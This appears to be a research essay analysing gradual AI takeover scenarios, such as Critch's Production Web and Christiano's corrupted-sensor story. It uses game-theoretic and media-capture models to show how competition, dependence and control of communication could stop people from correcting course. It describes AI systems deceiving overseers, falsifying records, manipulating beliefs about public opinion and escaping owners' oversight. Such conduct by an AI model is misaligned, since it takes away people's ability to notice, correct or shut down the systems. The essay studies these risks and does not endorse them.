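The Flash Economy, with its news sites, appears to be the only published version of the Production Web that includes automated media companies. No published version appears to include lobbying or public relations firms. In Grey and Segerie's retelling, the companies rely on relocating instead.

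Other stories by Critch come closer. In one, from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), AI systems influence politics openly. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to regard them as friends. People train or ask many of the robots to argue that they are conscious and deserve moral rights, and more and more places grant them these rights. AI advisers win public debates so reliably that some politicians all but promise to approve whatever their adviser recommends. Some countries later let AI systems hold office. Robots then take over most jobs and become the majority of consumers and voters. When solar panels replace farmland and people begin to starve, they protest but lack the votes or money to change anything.

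By the end of this story, people know exactly what is happening to them. Communication matters earlier, when people decide who can vote. The robots' arguments may be sincere or correct, and neuroscientists and animal rights advocates support them for their own reasons. If the robots did not advocate for themselves, they would still take most of the jobs but would need another way to win a majority of the vote.

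Critch and Tsimerman include lobbying in a separate story about a war between governments and robotics companies. The companies lobby for more defence spending and for permission to defend their home countries themselves, but legislatures are slow to agree and make no decision. The companies' resentment of the government then helps to start the war.

The Production Web story could easily include lobbying firms. Its companies already buy materials, electricity and construction from one another, and they could buy exemptions from regulation in the same way. Each company would pay for rules that favoured itself, so it would not have to pay to protect its competitors.

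### The stories side by side

The last column of the table shows the result of deleting the communication step. "Same" means that the plot contains no such step or does not depend on it, though a real society might not suffer the same fate.

| Story | What people know | What blocks correction | When it becomes irreversible | Without the communication step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascended economy (2016) | They could see it coming | Governments cannot enforce bans on services that no company runs | Once companies need no human customers or owners | Same |
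| *What failure looks like*, part I (2019) | Vague unease; elites disagree | Manipulation, captured regulators, competition between states | No distinct moment | Becomes a story about competition |
| Production Web 1a and 1b (2021) | Little about how the companies work; certainty comes late | Opaque accounts, then dependence and defended facilities | Before people are certain | Same |
| Production Web 1c (2021) | More, through company reports; some want a shutdown | Competition between states, dependence, fear of civil war | Before people are certain | Same |
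| Flash Economy (2021) | Mostly the benefits; executives and some agencies know more | Speed, gifts, selected news, defended facilities | By some point in the second year | Probably the same, but slower |
| Christiano's sensor story (2021) | That they no longer understand the systems | Military rivalry, complexity, evidence nobody can check | Before the sensors fail | Control is still lost; the final disaster needs another cause |
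| Production Web, 2023 version | The turning point is hard to see; certainty comes late | Disagreement about when to stop, then dependence | Unclear, since a very costly shutdown may remain possible | Same |
| Industrial dehumanization (2024) | Some know and accept it | Successionists' wealth and influence | Once industries can run without people | Uncertain, because successionists partly hide their aims |
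| Production Web, 2025 retelling | A great deal; governments pass laws | Relocation, competition between states, dependence | Once automated systems run power, water and food | Same |
| Robot majority (2025) | Everything, by the end | Too few votes and too little money | Once robots outnumber human voters | Robots need another route to a majority |

The communication step matters most in Christiano's two stories, where people never get reliable knowledge of the danger in time. In most versions of the Production Web, people become certain of the danger, but their dependence on the AI systems stops them from acting.

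### Why people keep deploying the systems

In a story where a single AI system becomes overwhelmingly powerful within days, people have no time to react, so the author only has to explain how the system became so capable. If the change takes years, with accidents and warnings along the way, the author also has to explain why companies and governments keep deploying AI.

The usual explanation is competitive pressure. Researchers who have compared these stories say that when competitive pressure is weaker and people respond more sensibly to warnings, the AI systems must be more capable or harder to correct for the story still to end in disaster.

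However, AI systems that are harder to correct are more dangerous only up to a point. If no repair works even on weak systems, the early accidents will probably frighten people into stopping, and if every repair works, there is no disaster. The danger is greatest when repairs work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones, because each successful repair encourages people to deploy more AI and trust it with more decisions.

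In Christiano's sensor story, people put great effort into repairs, so the competitive pressure can be weaker than in the Production Web. But the systems must be harder to align, and capable enough to seize sensors and defeat anyone who resists. In the Production Web, people put less effort into repairs and the signs of trouble are plainer, so the pressure has to be stronger. The systems there need less ability to seize power because companies hand it to them. The first part of *What failure looks like* has few visible disasters, so moderate pressure is enough, and the systems never have to seize anything by force.

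Real competition may be weaker than the Production Web story requires. In a comment under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, one reader objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. If the reader is right, either the story fails or something other than competition has to keep people from stopping, and control of communication is an obvious candidate.

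### Whether control of communication can replace competitive pressure

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by automating more of its work, and would lose $1,000 million in a catastrophe. Its managers correctly put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. If the company were the only source of the danger, stopping would save it $200 million on average, so it would stop. To keep it going, someone would have to convince the managers that the chance was below 1 per cent.

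Now suppose there are 100 such companies, and that when one of them stops, the danger falls by only a hundredth. Stopping alone saves the company an average of $2 million and costs it $10 million, so it carries on even though its managers have accurate beliefs. If they were certain of catastrophe, they would only break even by stopping. In symbols, a company that considers only its own interests carries on when

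g > d × s × L

Here g is the company's gain from automating, including any trade it would otherwise lose to rivals, and d is the chance of catastrophe that its managers believe in. The share of the danger that the company's own restraint would remove is s, and its loss in a catastrophe is L. Control of communication can lower d. Competition raises g, and s is lower when many other companies will not stop.

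In this simple model, control of communication can take the place of competitive pressure in making a company or government carry on, if that company or government could remove most of the danger by itself. The same is true of a group whose members can hold one another to an agreement. If all 100 companies could sign and enforce an agreement, their joint restraint would remove the whole danger, and their beliefs about the danger would again determine the outcome. Without an enforceable agreement, they would carry on anyway, so a campaign to reassure them would add little.

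A story that relies less on competition and more on deception also needs more capable AI, as the trade-off implies. An AI system that keeps voters, officials and scientists from recognising a danger for years must be very good at persuasion or at falsifying evidence, whereas a company only has to charge less to undercut its rivals.

Adding rivals affects competition and deception differently. Each new competitor makes it harder for any one company to hold back, but it might also profit by exposing the others. Deception by many systems is most plausible when they all benefit from the public's ignorance, like the DAOs, or when people cannot understand what an honest system tells them, as in the sensor story. The pressure to compete continues even after everyone understands it, whereas a lie about the danger usually stops working once people see through it. Even then, people who discover that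 their records are false may still not know what true records would show.

AI systems that control communication can also make competition look stronger than it is. In the sensor story, AI systems show people forecasts of what would happen if their country stopped and China did not. Christiano treats these forecasts as good. If the systems exaggerated the consequences, or hid that China was also willing to stop, officials would feel the same pressure to continue, even though they might have been able to reach an agreement.

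## How competition and dependence can remove human control without any deception

To isolate the effect of competition, suppose that nobody misleads anybody. Ten actors, such as companies or states, each choose whether to hand their important decisions to AI systems. An actor that delegates gains 3 because it works faster and more cheaply. It also does damage worth 1 to each of the ten, including itself, because every delegation makes the economy a little harder for people to steer. All ten know these numbers and know that the others know them.

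Delegating brings an actor 3 and costs it 1, so it comes out 2 ahead whatever the others do. If k of the other nine delegate, its result is:

delegating: 3 − (k + 1) = 2 − k

holding back: −k

| Others who delegate | Result if the actor delegates | Result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 |
| 9 | −7 | −9 |

All ten therefore delegate, and each ends up at −7 instead of the 0 they would have had if none had delegated. Game theorists call delegating a "dominant strategy" in this case because it is each actor's best choice whatever the others do. Each delegation gives one actor 3 and takes 10 from the group.

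The actors already know what this table shows, so they would delegate whether or not a newspaper published it. Talking to each other does not help either, as long as they can break promises without penalty.

### What the game leaves out

Real companies and states can sometimes make binding agreements. Suppose some of the ten sign a contract that a court will enforce. Once four have signed, a delegation by one of them gains the signatories 3 but loses them 4 in total, so they do better by all holding back. If the other six delegate, the signatories get −6 each, rather than the −7 they would get if all ten delegated. But the six outsiders get −3 each, so everyone would rather be an outsider. To grow, the agreement needs some way to penalise those who stay out.

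Real actors also face each other more than once. If the ten play the game every year, each can hold back for as long as the others do and delegate forever once anyone cheats. An actor that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 7 in every later one. Holding back is in each actor's interest as long as it values next year's result at least two-ninths (about 22 per cent) as much as this year's. But this works only if the actors notice cheating reasonably soon, and if a cheater can't get so far ahead that the others can no longer hurt it. Honest information therefore matters in the repeated game, even though it made no difference in the single round.

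A regulator could end the problem by fining each delegation more than 2. All ten actors would vote for such a regulator, since it would leave them at 0 instead of −7. The game proves that full knowledge is not always enough to prevent a bad outcome, but a story based on it is incomplete without a reason why well-informed people fail to get a rule that would benefit them all.

Whether the group should delegate also depends on how much damage delegation does. If each delegation did damage of only 0.2 to each actor, the group would lose 2 in total and gain 3, so it would be right to delegate.

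### When laid-off workers are also customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) worked out a version in which the damage is lost sales. Companies replace workers with AI, the workers have less to spend, and every company in the sector sells less, even though all the companies can foresee this.

In one of their illustrations, with the numbers rounded, a worker costs 100 and AI does the same job for 30, saving the company 70. The laid-off worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the sector's products. The sector therefore loses 35 in sales. If seven companies share the market equally, the company that laid the worker off bears only 5 of that loss, and its rivals bear the other 30.

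Each further task is also harder to automate than the last, so companies stop at some point. With s for the saving per task, ℓ for the lost sales, N for the number of companies and k for how quickly automation gets harder, the share of tasks they automate is:

each company's own choice = (s − ℓ/N) / k

best choice for all the companies together = (s − ℓ) / k

With very many companies, the numbers above give 70/k and 35/k, so the companies automate twice as much as would be best for their own profits. More competition makes this worse because each company bears a smaller part of the loss. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would automate only as much as was best for its profits.

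Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that voluntary promises are "cheap talk", because promising doesn't change a company's best choice. A universal basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't help either, because they don't change what a company gains by automating one more task. A tax on each automated task would help if it equalled the loss that automating the task causes rivals, which is 30 in the example with seven companies.

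This single-round theoretical model does not show how much real companies over-automate. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little instead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that earlier technologies often led to better jobs eventually, though the displaced workers tended to suffer lasting losses.

In the model, automation hurts companies' profits because they need human customers, so their owners have a selfish reason to support the tax. That reason disappears as companies come to sell mainly to one another, like those in the production web. With no human customers, ℓ would be zero and automation would no longer hurt profits, but workers would still lose their wages. Businesses might therefore support regulation early on and lose interest later, when people's position was getting worse.

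### States competing for automated companies

In Critch's version 1c, states that want to regulate automated companies lose them to states with looser rules. A variant of the game shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose an automated industry pays 30 in tax and can move freely between ten states. If all ten require human oversight, each collects 3. If some drop the requirement, the whole industry moves to those states and they share the 30, but each state that drops it causes damage of 1 to each of the ten.

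The first state to drop the oversight requirement goes from 3 to 29. The others now get nothing from the industry and still suffer the damage, so they follow. When all ten have dropped the requirement, each collects 3 again but suffers damage of 10, for a total of −7. A state that restored its rules alone would fall to −9. The industry is no bigger than at the start, so the states have given up human oversight and each has the same share as before.

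Few real industries are this mobile. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that AI companies can transfer their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, as other digital companies already do. But a company can move its profits on paper far more easily than its data centres or customers, and a country with a large market can impose rules on whatever companies sell there. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, in the country where people use the model, so that a company would save nothing by moving elsewhere.

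Their tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, and would exempt services that companies sell to one another. It would therefore cover an economy that still serves people, but a production web whose companies trade only with one another could escape it.

Military rivalry is harder to escape, because a state cannot protect itself by controlling access to its market. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that, in a race to automate AI research, officials might knowingly accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If they are right about officials, better warnings alone would not stop the race. Reliable inspection might, because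 each side partly fears that the other is secretly continuing.

### How people lose leverage

People who want to change an economy have so far had bargaining power because companies and governments needed them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting and boycotts, from the implicit influence people have because institutions depend on their work. They think the implicit kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. They note that in the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending around 70 per cent.

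If AI systems did most of the work, a strike would no longer stop production. Households without wages would also have less to spend, so a boycott would cost companies less. And a government that had automated its police and army would not have to worry that they might refuse an order.

Taxes on labour are the largest source of government revenue, as Irwin and colleagues point out. They use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from them:

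largest labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

Here a is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and e measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to the tax. If e is 0.5, an illustrative value, the limit is about 46 per cent of GDP when labour earns 60 per cent of all income, 18 per cent when it earns 20 per cent, and 5 per cent when it earns 5 per cent. In the last case, a government would have to rely on taxes on companies, capital or consumption, and would lose little revenue if its citizens stopped working.

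Redistribution would not give people their leverage back, even if it could keep everyone comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would shift the burden onto the state, which would then have economic power over its citizens instead of depending on them. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, went further in a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, saying that citizens without jobs would have little to do but campaign for a larger share of the income from AI. He expects that governments could not tolerate today's freedom to protest if 30 or 40 per cent of people had all day to use it. He also expects that governments would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work.

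The latest American figures are consistent with the beginning of such a trend. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that labour received 53.0 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026. This preliminary figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the early 1950s the share was about 65 per cent (Hiring Lab, 2026). The series covers only about three-quarters of the economy, so it is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give.

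AI probably explains little of this decline. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long fall to weaker trade unions and to manufacturing jobs moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent factor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hours worked rose by 0.2 per cent over the year to the third quarter, while output rose by 2.3 per cent. Companies still need workers, even though workers are getting a smaller share of what they help to produce.

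A falling labour share is an imperfect sign that people are losing leverage, because leverage depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. Dockworkers earn a tiny part of national income but can halt a country's trade, while well-paid managers may have no leverage if software could replace them immediately. A better early warning would be an increase in how long companies and governments could keep operating without their staff.

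### Oil-rich states as a test

Some governments already depend relatively little on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with what political scientists call "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or other resources. They write that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep the elites and the army loyal.

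Michael Ross's classic study, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even after adjusting for income. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found tentative evidence for several explanations, including low taxes combined with generous public spending, and larger security forces.

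Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons can miss lasting differences between countries. A country with weak institutions and little industry may depend on oil and lack democracy without oil being the cause. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods, some going back to the nineteenth century, and tested whether each became more authoritarian as its reliance on oil and minerals grew. They found no such tendency, and in some tests greater reliance went together with more democracy.

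Haber and Menaldo's design fits the AI case better than Ross's, because the question is what happens to a given country as its government comes to need its people less. Their result is good evidence that a government doesn't automatically take away its citizens' rights once it has another source of income. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

Even the most oil-dependent government still needs human soldiers, officials and engineers, whether citizens or foreigners. Advanced AI might replace all of them, so the oil states cannot show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody. Oil income also depends on foreign buyers and can collapse, which may force a government to rely on its taxpayers again.

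Besides, these studies measure how democratic a country is. A ruling family that lives on oil money and ignores its subjects is still a group of people in control. At most, then, the oil states show how a population can lose influence over its rulers, not how rulers can lose control of the economy that pays them. Many authoritarian governments also censor the press, so even Ross's pattern may not show the effect of money alone.

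### Why shutting down becomes more expensive

While people are losing leverage over AI systems, they are also coming to depend on them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI systems could start by writing emails, then run projects and departments, and eventually manage supply chains that no person could manage. People would lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. Kulveit and colleagues add that the skills may start to disappear before the jobs do, because few people will train for work they expect machines to take.

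Suppose a country has eight months of supplies and would need six months to get human-run farms and power stations working again. It could switch off its automated systems and survive, though those six months would be hard. Over the next decade, its experienced farmers and engineers retire, and a restart would now take two years. If its supplies still last only eight months, switching off the systems would cause a famine.

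The country could avoid this by storing more food and paying people to maintain old skills. Governments already pay for things they hope never to need, such as armies and grain reserves. But each precaution costs money that a less careful rival can spend on growth, so the competition that pushes a country to automate also discourages it from paying for the ability to go back.

A well-informed public could reopen the farms and train new engineers first, then shut the systems down once it could live without them. This would do far less harm than shutting them down overnight. Dependence therefore stops an informed public from shutting the systems down mainly when people understood the danger too late or when competition keeps them from preparing. Even if nobody lies to them, people can be slow to understand the danger because the systems are opaque or life is comfortable, as in Critch's stories.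 If competition keeps people from preparing, the explanation is again the missing agreement.

### Why an obedient company would harm its owners

In an exchange with Critch about the Production Web, Christiano asked why automated companies would turn against their shareholders. He agreed that competition makes companies produce and reinvest a great deal, but he did not think it determines what they do with the proceeds. A company that did what its owners wanted could be fully automated, trade with the rest of the web and still pay out its profits. If food or oxygen became scarce, it would spend money on those. He asked which decision, by which company, would change this.

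Critch answered with a story about a company's board and its automated chief executive. At first the board meets with the system regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to hold fewer. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Boards at competing companies also reduce their oversight. They all wish the others would stop, but they reach no agreement, and competition law may even hinder one.

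Christiano thought that a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is misaligned, and is a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He also thought that looking after people would cost too little to be a serious competitive disadvantage. If most investors save 99 per cent of their income and one saves only 95, he estimated, she loses about half of her share of the world's wealth while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third. Either way, she could spend five times as much of her income as the others and remain rich.

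Critch was more worried about the early years, when small advantages in speed might add up before regulators reacted. The disagreement depends largely on how much work the meetings take. If a small team can check a company in a few days, skipping the check saves little work, and a sensible board would not skip it. If checking takes a large part of the effort of building the system, the temptation to skip it is much greater.

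Christiano's argument depends on honest communication between a company and its board, though not necessarily on a free press. He expected an aligned chief executive to explain to the board where things were heading. In Critch's reply, the board knows less and less because it has stopped asking, not because anyone deceives it. But the board could start asking again, and that would help unless it no longer understood the answers.

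### Whether the AI systems also have to be misaligned

Some researchers conclude from this exchange that the story depends on AI systems drifting away from what their owners want and on people failing to agree to slow down. They argue that if either problem were solved, the story would no longer be very plausible.

Critch replies that alignment comes in degrees. 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so a system that is 99.99 per cent aligned may still be unsafe. This calculation applies only if small errors build on one another and nobody corrects them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any misaligned AI, because a society can drift away from what people want even while each system follows its instructions.

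The ten-actor game supports them up to a point. Even if all ten AI systems were perfectly obedient, their owners would still end up at −7. But obedient systems would stop when told to. Once the owners had an enforceable agreement, they could switch the systems off and return to 0, provided that the damage was reversible and they could still live without the systems. With disobedient systems, the agreement might come too late. Misalignment therefore makes it much harder for people to get out of a bad position that competition alone can create.

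### Owners, voters and armies

Even without jobs, some people would still own the companies. Wiblin asked Duvenaud why people would not become richer and more powerful than ever, since all the profits would flow back to them. Duvenaud answered that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings once held absolute power but ended up as figureheads. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent income.

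The aristocrats are a weak comparison, because they owned land while other people built and owned the factories, whereas shareholders in AI companies would own the new source of wealth. The kings fit better, since they let ministers and parliaments govern on their behalf until they could no longer take the power back. But both groups lost to other people, who had their own ambitions and could organise. Automated companies would escape their owners' control in the same way only if the AIs running them had different goals from the owners, which is again a question of alignment. Even if the owners keep control, people without shares could lose all influence.

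Ownership protects people only if the owners know what their companies are doing. Duvenaud's aristocrats could see the factories going up and knew many of the people who built them, so they did not fail out of ignorance. Modern shareholders often know little about the companies they own, and usually do well anyway because the law and the market make managers pay them. An owner who relied entirely on an AI system's reports could not count on being paid if those reports were false.

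People without shares may still have a vote. Critics of the gradual scenarios ask what would stop a politician from winning by promising to feed the population instead of building ever more machines. Duvenaud expects many politicians to make such promises and then find they have no effective way to keep them, because every party in power faces the same foreign competition. Voters would understand their problem and choose a new government each time, to no effect. This is plausible for a small country that depends on foreign companies. A superpower has much more room to act, and its voters would have reason to ask why their government hadn't used it. Elections also help only if candidates can reach voters and voters can find out afterwards who kept their promises.

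Another objection is that governments, particularly those of the superpowers, still have the laws and armies to stop any company. Its proponents estimate that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together account for about two-fifths of the world economy and an even larger share of AI and computing. These powers have invaded small countries over much less than the survival of humanity, and they have avoided a nuclear war with one another.

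The ten-actor game shows why having so few decision-makers matters. Suppose two governments control five actors each. If one government lets all five of its actors delegate, each of them gains 3 but suffers 5 in damage, a net loss of 2. Each government would therefore hold back without a treaty, whatever the other did.

Rivalry can undo this result. The same decision lowers the payoff of each of the other government's actors by 5, so the government that delegates loses 2 per actor but gains a lead of 3. If it cares about its lead as much as about its own welfare, it delegates. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that rivals in AI would think this way, and they propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival project that aims at dominance. A giant data centre is a visible target for such a threat, unlike thousands of ordinary companies that each automate a little more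 every year. A state that wanted to stop a rival's companies from automating would also usually be just as dependent on its own companies.

An army can help only if its government knows what to stop. Officials have to find the companies that break the rules, and each government must be able to tell whether the other is secretly doing what both have forbidden. The objection therefore depends on accurate records and reliable inspections, even if the public never sees them.

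### Advisers that warn their users

If AI systems do what their users want and do not lie to them, presidents and chief executives will have extremely capable advisers to warn them when they are heading for disaster. These leaders would be very unlikely to cause human extinction by accident. Some researchers think this alone would prevent most multipolar catastrophes, because so few people would continue after being clearly warned that they would die.

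Leaders might still ignore the warning. People who build advanced AI already continue despite risks that some of them rate as high, often because they expect a competitor to build it if they don't. An honest adviser can also be wrong. In one scenario, governments hand military decisions to AI systems that excel at almost everything else but are poor at judging when an opponent will back down. The systems recommend automatic threats in good faith, and the threats start a war. Sceptics reply that a system able to run a country's defence should also be able to forecast such a war, and that governments would test the system first.

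This objection depends on open communication more than the others do. It assumes that the adviser tells the truth, that the leader can judge whether it does, and that no other system stands between them. If AI systems controlled what leaders heard, the protection would disappear.

Yet honest advice would not always be enough. In the ten-actor game, an honest adviser who cared only about its own client would recommend delegating, because delegating is worth 2 more to the client whatever the others do. If all ten advisers did this, each client would end up with −7 even though no adviser had lied. The advisers could get a better result by negotiating an agreement among all ten, with inspections and penalties, but each client would then have to trust what the other nine advisers reported about their own side.

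## How control of communication can stop people from correcting course

Suppose a country is automating its farms, power stations and waterworks, and someone proposes keeping one in ten under human operation so that people could live without the machines if they had to. To get this safeguard, citizens must notice that they are losing the ability to go back, agree that they want to keep it, decide on a rule and enforce it.

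Hiding facts mainly affects whether people notice a problem. Power plant operators probably know how long a restart without AI would take, because they know who still works for them and when staff last ran a plant by hand. If they publish only prices and output, citizens see that electricity is cheap and reliable and have little reason to ask about restarts. Hiding facts works best for slow, technical changes. It usually only delays noticing, because some consequences, such as a month of blackouts, can't be hidden. The delay stops people from correcting course only if the first sign they can see for themselves comes after the point of no return.

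A citizen may also understand the danger and stay silent because she thinks hardly anyone shares her view. A manipulator can keep her silent without changing her own opinion of the machines, by misleading her about what her neighbours think. It could fill online forums with posts from contented customers, for example, or remove reports of protest meetings. This is harder for her to detect than a lie about the price of electricity, which she can check herself, because she has almost no independent way to find out what ten million strangers think.

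Even when the public agrees that humans must operate power stations, a few hundred legislators and officials decide how the rule is worded. Lobbyists can accept the principle but change a definition, so that a power station counts as human-operated if one employee watches a screen. Voters then believe they have the safeguard they wanted. Lobbyists don't have to lie to do this, and they often know things that officials need to know. But regulatory capture becomes easier when fewer people can judge the details.

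Inspectors enforce laws using records of things like who was on shift and whether the manual controls still work, so false records can make even a well-written law unenforceable. Citizens also use these records to judge whether the law is working, so false ones keep them from noticing that it has failed. In Christiano's story about corrupted sensors, people lose their last means of checking in this way.

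A manipulator who wants to prevent correction only has to block the cheapest of these steps.

### When beliefs decide the outcome

In the delegation game, each of the ten actors does best by delegating, no matter what it expects the others to do. Changing its beliefs about the others therefore doesn't change its best choice, and talk without enforcement changes little. Those beliefs do matter when people decide whether to join a protest, a strike or a new party, because they want to take part only if enough others will.

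Suppose a person who joins a successful campaign gains 10, and joining costs her 4 whether or not the campaign succeeds. If she stays at home, she gets 0. With p for the chance of success:

expected result of joining = 10p − 4

She joins if p is above 0.4. The 10 has to be something she gets only by taking part, such as self-respect or a say in what happens next. If success were worth 10 to everyone, even those who stayed at home, she would join only if her presence raised the chance of success by more than 0.4. One person's presence would never make that much difference in a large campaign, so everyone would leave the work to others.

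Now suppose the campaign needs 60 people out of 100. If each expects all the others to come, they all come and each gains 6. If each expects nobody else to come, they all stay home, and anyone who came alone would lose 4. Both outcomes are stable, and the people and their wishes are the same in each.

Perhaps 80 of the 100 want the campaign to succeed, but most of them think they are in a minority and put the chance of success at 0.2. Joining would then leave each of them worse off by 2 on average, so they stay at home. An honest poll might raise their estimate to 0.7, and joining would then leave each of them better off by 3 on average. The poll has to be public, though, because the campaign needs its result to be common knowledge. If each person received the result in a private letter, she would know that 79 others agreed with her, but not that they knew it too, and she might expect them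 to stay at home because they had the same doubt.

A small distortion is enough when people are close to the threshold. Lowering someone's estimate from 0.45 to 0.35 turns an expected gain of 0.5 into an expected loss of 0.5. If she puts the chance at 0.9, a manipulator has to cut her estimate by more than half. Control of communication should therefore work best early, before a movement has had any visible success.

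In practice, correcting course usually involves both games. Citizens have to talk to each other to coordinate on electing a government that will regulate. That government then has to impose penalties, because talk alone won't stop companies from delegating.

A treaty can turn one game into the other. Suppose the ten actors draft a treaty that fines each delegation 3 and takes effect only if all ten sign, so no actor risks being the only one to hold back. If preparing to sign lowers an actor's payoff by 1, and success would raise it from −7 to 0, an actor prepares to sign when it thinks the chance that the other nine will sign is above one in seven. A false report that one of the ten secretly plans to refuse could keep the rest from signing. Control of communication can therefore matter even where competition is the underlying problem, if the treaty could be enforced.

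### Propaganda that people expect

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) presents a model in which propaganda can work even when people know the source has a reason to exaggerate. In the model, a regime falls only if enough citizens join an uprising. Citizens have imperfect information about how well the regime could resist, and the regime can produce propaganda that, taken at face value, makes it look stronger than it is. The citizens are rational and understand the regime's motives, but they can't fully separate the exaggeration from the truth in what they observe.

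A simple example, much cruder than Edmond's model, shows how deception can prevent an uprising even when people suspect it. A strong regime parades 600 tanks. A weak one parades 300 real tanks and 300 wooden ones. Everyone knows that weak regimes do this, but spectators can't tell the two parades apart. Suppose one regime in three is weak, and an uprising succeeds against a weak regime but not a strong one. The chance of success is then one in three, which is below the 0.4 people need before they will join, so they stay at home. If they knew the regime was weak, they would join.

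Automated companies could in the same way exaggerate the defences around their facilities, or the hardship that would follow a shutdown. People who were certain that the companies were dangerous might then give up because resistance looked hopeless. In Grey and Segerie's retelling of the Production Web, people stop resisting partly because it looks hopeless, though they do depend on the companies as much as they think.

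Edmond's model has no opposition leader who could send people to check whether the regime is as strong as it appears, so it describes propaganda that no organised rival answers. An independent source that people trusted could considerably weaken the propaganda's effect.

### What it costs to silence the press

Media capture occurs when ownership, payment or threats lead news outlets to serve the people they are meant to report on. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models when a government can afford this. In the model, voters can't tell whether the politician in office is good or bad before the next election. If she is bad, the news outlets may find proof. She can then offer each outlet money or favours to keep quiet, and voters re-elect her unless at least one outlet publishes it.

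Suppose there are six outlets and five have agreed to stay silent. The sixth could publish alone and win the whole audience, so it will not accept less than the whole audience is worth. Every outlet is in this position, and the politician therefore has to pay each one as if it were the only outlet with the story. She silences them all if

n × τ × a ≤ r

where n is the number of outlets, a is what an outlet would earn by publishing alone, and r is what re-election is worth to her. The remaining term, τ, is what it costs her to get one dollar's worth of benefit to an outlet. It is low for a state broadcaster or for a newspaper whose owner also sells cars and wants import restrictions. It is high for an outlet with no other business, or where prosecutors watch for bribes.

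As an example with invented numbers, let a be $2 million, τ be 1.5 and r be $20 million. Each outlet then costs $3 million to silence. The politician will pay $18 million to silence six outlets but not $21 million to silence seven, so voters learn the truth if there are seven. Competition between outlets raises the total for six to $18 million, from the $3 million it would be if she only had to replace the audience income each would earn when all six published.

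Besley and Prat also considered outlets that choose how much to spend on reporting. In that case, the government buys off only the ones that investigate well, since the others rarely find anything. A country with hundreds of outlets may be poorly protected if only three or four of them can uncover a complicated story. Besley and Prat add that a country without scandals may have either a very independent press or a very obedient one, so a lack of bad news is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

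Besley and Prat's evidence from 88 countries fits the model. Heads of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned more than 30 per cent of the newspaper market, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. The average was 10.8 years where the five largest outlets had more than 75 per cent of the market, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn against reading these differences as cause and effect. A leader who stays in power for a long time also has more time to take over the newspapers.

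The model assumes that outlets can hide true news but cannot invent false news, and that one honest outlet is enough to inform everybody. Cheap machine-written stories could undermine both assumptions. If readers saw fifty convincing versions of the scandal, forty-nine of them false, the honest outlet might publish the true version and still not inform anyone. The number of outlets could also be misleading. If seven newspapers took their reports from the same AI system, a government or company might need to influence only that system.

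### The price list in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, kept unusually detailed records of the bribes he paid to take control of the country's democracy. He demanded signed receipts and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the prices he paid between 1998 and 2000.

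Montesinos paid most of the politicians between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and most senior judges $5,000 to $10,000. He paid the largest television channel $1.5 million a month. In total, he spent less than $300,000 a month on the politicians he needed for a majority in Congress, perhaps $250,000 on judges, for whom the records are incomplete, and more than $3 million on television.

McMillan and Zoido give two explanations for the difference. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed ten more votes for a majority. He paid twelve members of other parties to switch and another five to stay in their parties and inform for him. If one had asked for too much, he could have approached somebody else. But he needed every widely watched channel, because any one of them could expose him, as in Besley and Prat's model.

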